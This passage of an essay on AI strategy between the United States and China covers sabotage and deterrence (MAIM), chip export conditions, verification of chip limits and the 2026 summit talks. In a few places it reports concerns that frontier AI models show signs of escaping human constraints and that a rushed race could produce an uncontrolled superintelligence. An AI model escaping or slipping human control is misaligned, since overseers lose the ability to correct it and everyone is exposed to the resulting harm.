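The sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training elsewhere or put its chips underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other covert attacks, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Suitable security would be hard to design. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it would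 have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work.

Even a government confident in its hackers might be afraid to use them. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint.

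Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics by restating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. Delaney has put numbers on the dispute. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the Americans will back down:

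0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Those are one researcher's guesses, but a one-in-four chance is too high for officials to ignore when deciding about denial. That figure also excludes cases in which China attacks and the Americans do not back down. The critics give good reasons to doubt that sabotage would keep the peace, but their reasons for thinking nobody would try it are weaker, because a frightened government may overestimate its own hackers.

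China might also try to disrupt the supply of chips. Triolo warns in The Cairo Review that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI on chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

### Replies from those who favour denial

Supporters of denial can answer that a rival with less compute has fewer means of doing harm, which is partly true. If China had weaker models, its AI hackers would be weaker too, and the tests of Kimi K3 suggest they already are. But China doesn't need AI chips to fire its existing missiles. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage power grids and data centres badly enough to set AI back by years.

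Powell's condition supports a narrower version of this reply. If the United States already had a 90 percent chance of winning, AI could add at most 10 points, and war would not be worthwhile for China if the fighting destroyed more than about 9 percent of the value at stake. A large, settled lead is therefore safer than one that is growing quickly. But the United States does not have such a lead over a nuclear-armed China, and to get one it would have to pass through the dangerous period in which its lead is growing quickly.

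A second reply is that a race could make the AI itself less safe. Suppose a developer needs six months to find out whether a powerful new model will obey its operators. With a nine-month lead, it has time to run the tests, but with a two-month lead it may skip them for fear of being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues think a race would push developers to neglect safety in this way, and that everyone could lose if one of them built a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

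But a lead over China does not give an American company time to spare if another American company is two months behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither is far ahead of the other. The lead would leave time for safety work only if all the leading American developers slowed down together. If they did, the shift in power would also slow, and China would have less reason to attack. Denial is much easier to defend as part of a joint slowdown than as a way to win sooner.

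The United States could also try to make sabotage hopeless by hardening data centres, hiding progress and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this strategy, consider it risky but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear rules. In the example above, if hardening halved China's chance of successful sabotage to 25 percent, the risk of war that China would accept would fall from about 15 percent to about 8 percent. Secrecy is the doubtful part of the strategy, because a rival that can't see US progress may assume the worst.

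### How Chinese sources describe the race

How China responds depends on what its government believes about AI. Its national strategy is to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it could want that for its factories and hospitals without expecting superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that making language models larger will lead to it. Triolo believes Chinese officials know about the American talk of decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies.

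Beijing's scepticism about a decisive AI advantage lowers the risk of a preventive attack for now. It could also mean that Beijing changes its mind suddenly after years of doubt, when little time is left to negotiate.

There are signs that China's official view of AI risk is changing. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a post that month on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation that month, along with safety standards covering the whole life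 of a system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

The Qiushi essay warns that people could lose control of AI, which would threaten Americans as much as Chinese. Chinese officials complain instead that the chip controls are meant to contain China and that they disrupt trade. These complaints do not show that Beijing fears an American AI could disarm it, though Beijing would have little reason to publicize such a fear.

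### Conditional sales and verified limits

A government that fears both selling chips and refusing to sell them could attach conditions to sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified that they properly regulated their most powerful AI models. The H200 rule also sets conditions, but they mostly concern who uses the chips.

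He argues that chips suit this approach better than nuclear materials. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The agreement would still need a buyer who wanted the chips enough to accept inspectors, and Beijing has turned away most of the H200s that Washington would sell.

Powell finds the same commitment problem when states bargain over things that themselves add to power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Chips also add to power, so if Washington sold them to calm Beijing, it would make Beijing stronger in the next negotiation and might then face larger demands. Conditions on the sale reduce this problem only if Washington can still enforce them after delivery.

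Verified limits would apply to both sides. Each country might agree, for example, not to train a model above a certain size without telling the other. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip an identity number, listing it in a registry, and auditing chips at random. Inspectors could also send some chips a cryptographic challenge. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and inspectors could detect this without seeing anyone's data.

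Random checks can be powerful. If 5 percent of a country's registered chips were secretly at work on a forbidden project, and every challenge to such a chip exposed it, inspectors who tested 100 chips would have more than a 99 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

The weakness is that some chips may not be registered. China may already hold hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and Huawei makes its own. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous data centres, and says his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. Each side might then cheat out of fear that the other was cheating.

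Delaney mentions a promise that addresses Powell's problem more directly. The United States could write into the rules for its models that they must never help the US government overthrow a foreign government, and must block attempts to build a model without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also need a way to check that the models in secret use followed the published rules, and no one has yet offered one.

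*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. This strategy would rely less on agreement, and its great merit is that Washington can begin without Beijing's consent. It would also frighten Beijing less than a race would, although a country that can withstand every attack may still look threatening to one that cannot.

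### The talks of September and November 2026

The firmest results of the two leaders' 2026 meetings are about communication. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The November meeting in Shenzhen produced broader but less concrete statements. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but neither commits either country to a specific action.

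Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, so for now it is an American official's description of a conversation. Even a written version would leave open what counts as involvement, since a person who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is involved in some sense.

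None of these reported commitments would limit how much compute either country builds or how capable its models become, so they would do little to prevent the dangerous shift in power described in Powell's model. The incident channel could still help if a large training run in China failed without explanation, because Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the Americans had sabotaged it, and its officials would know whom to call.
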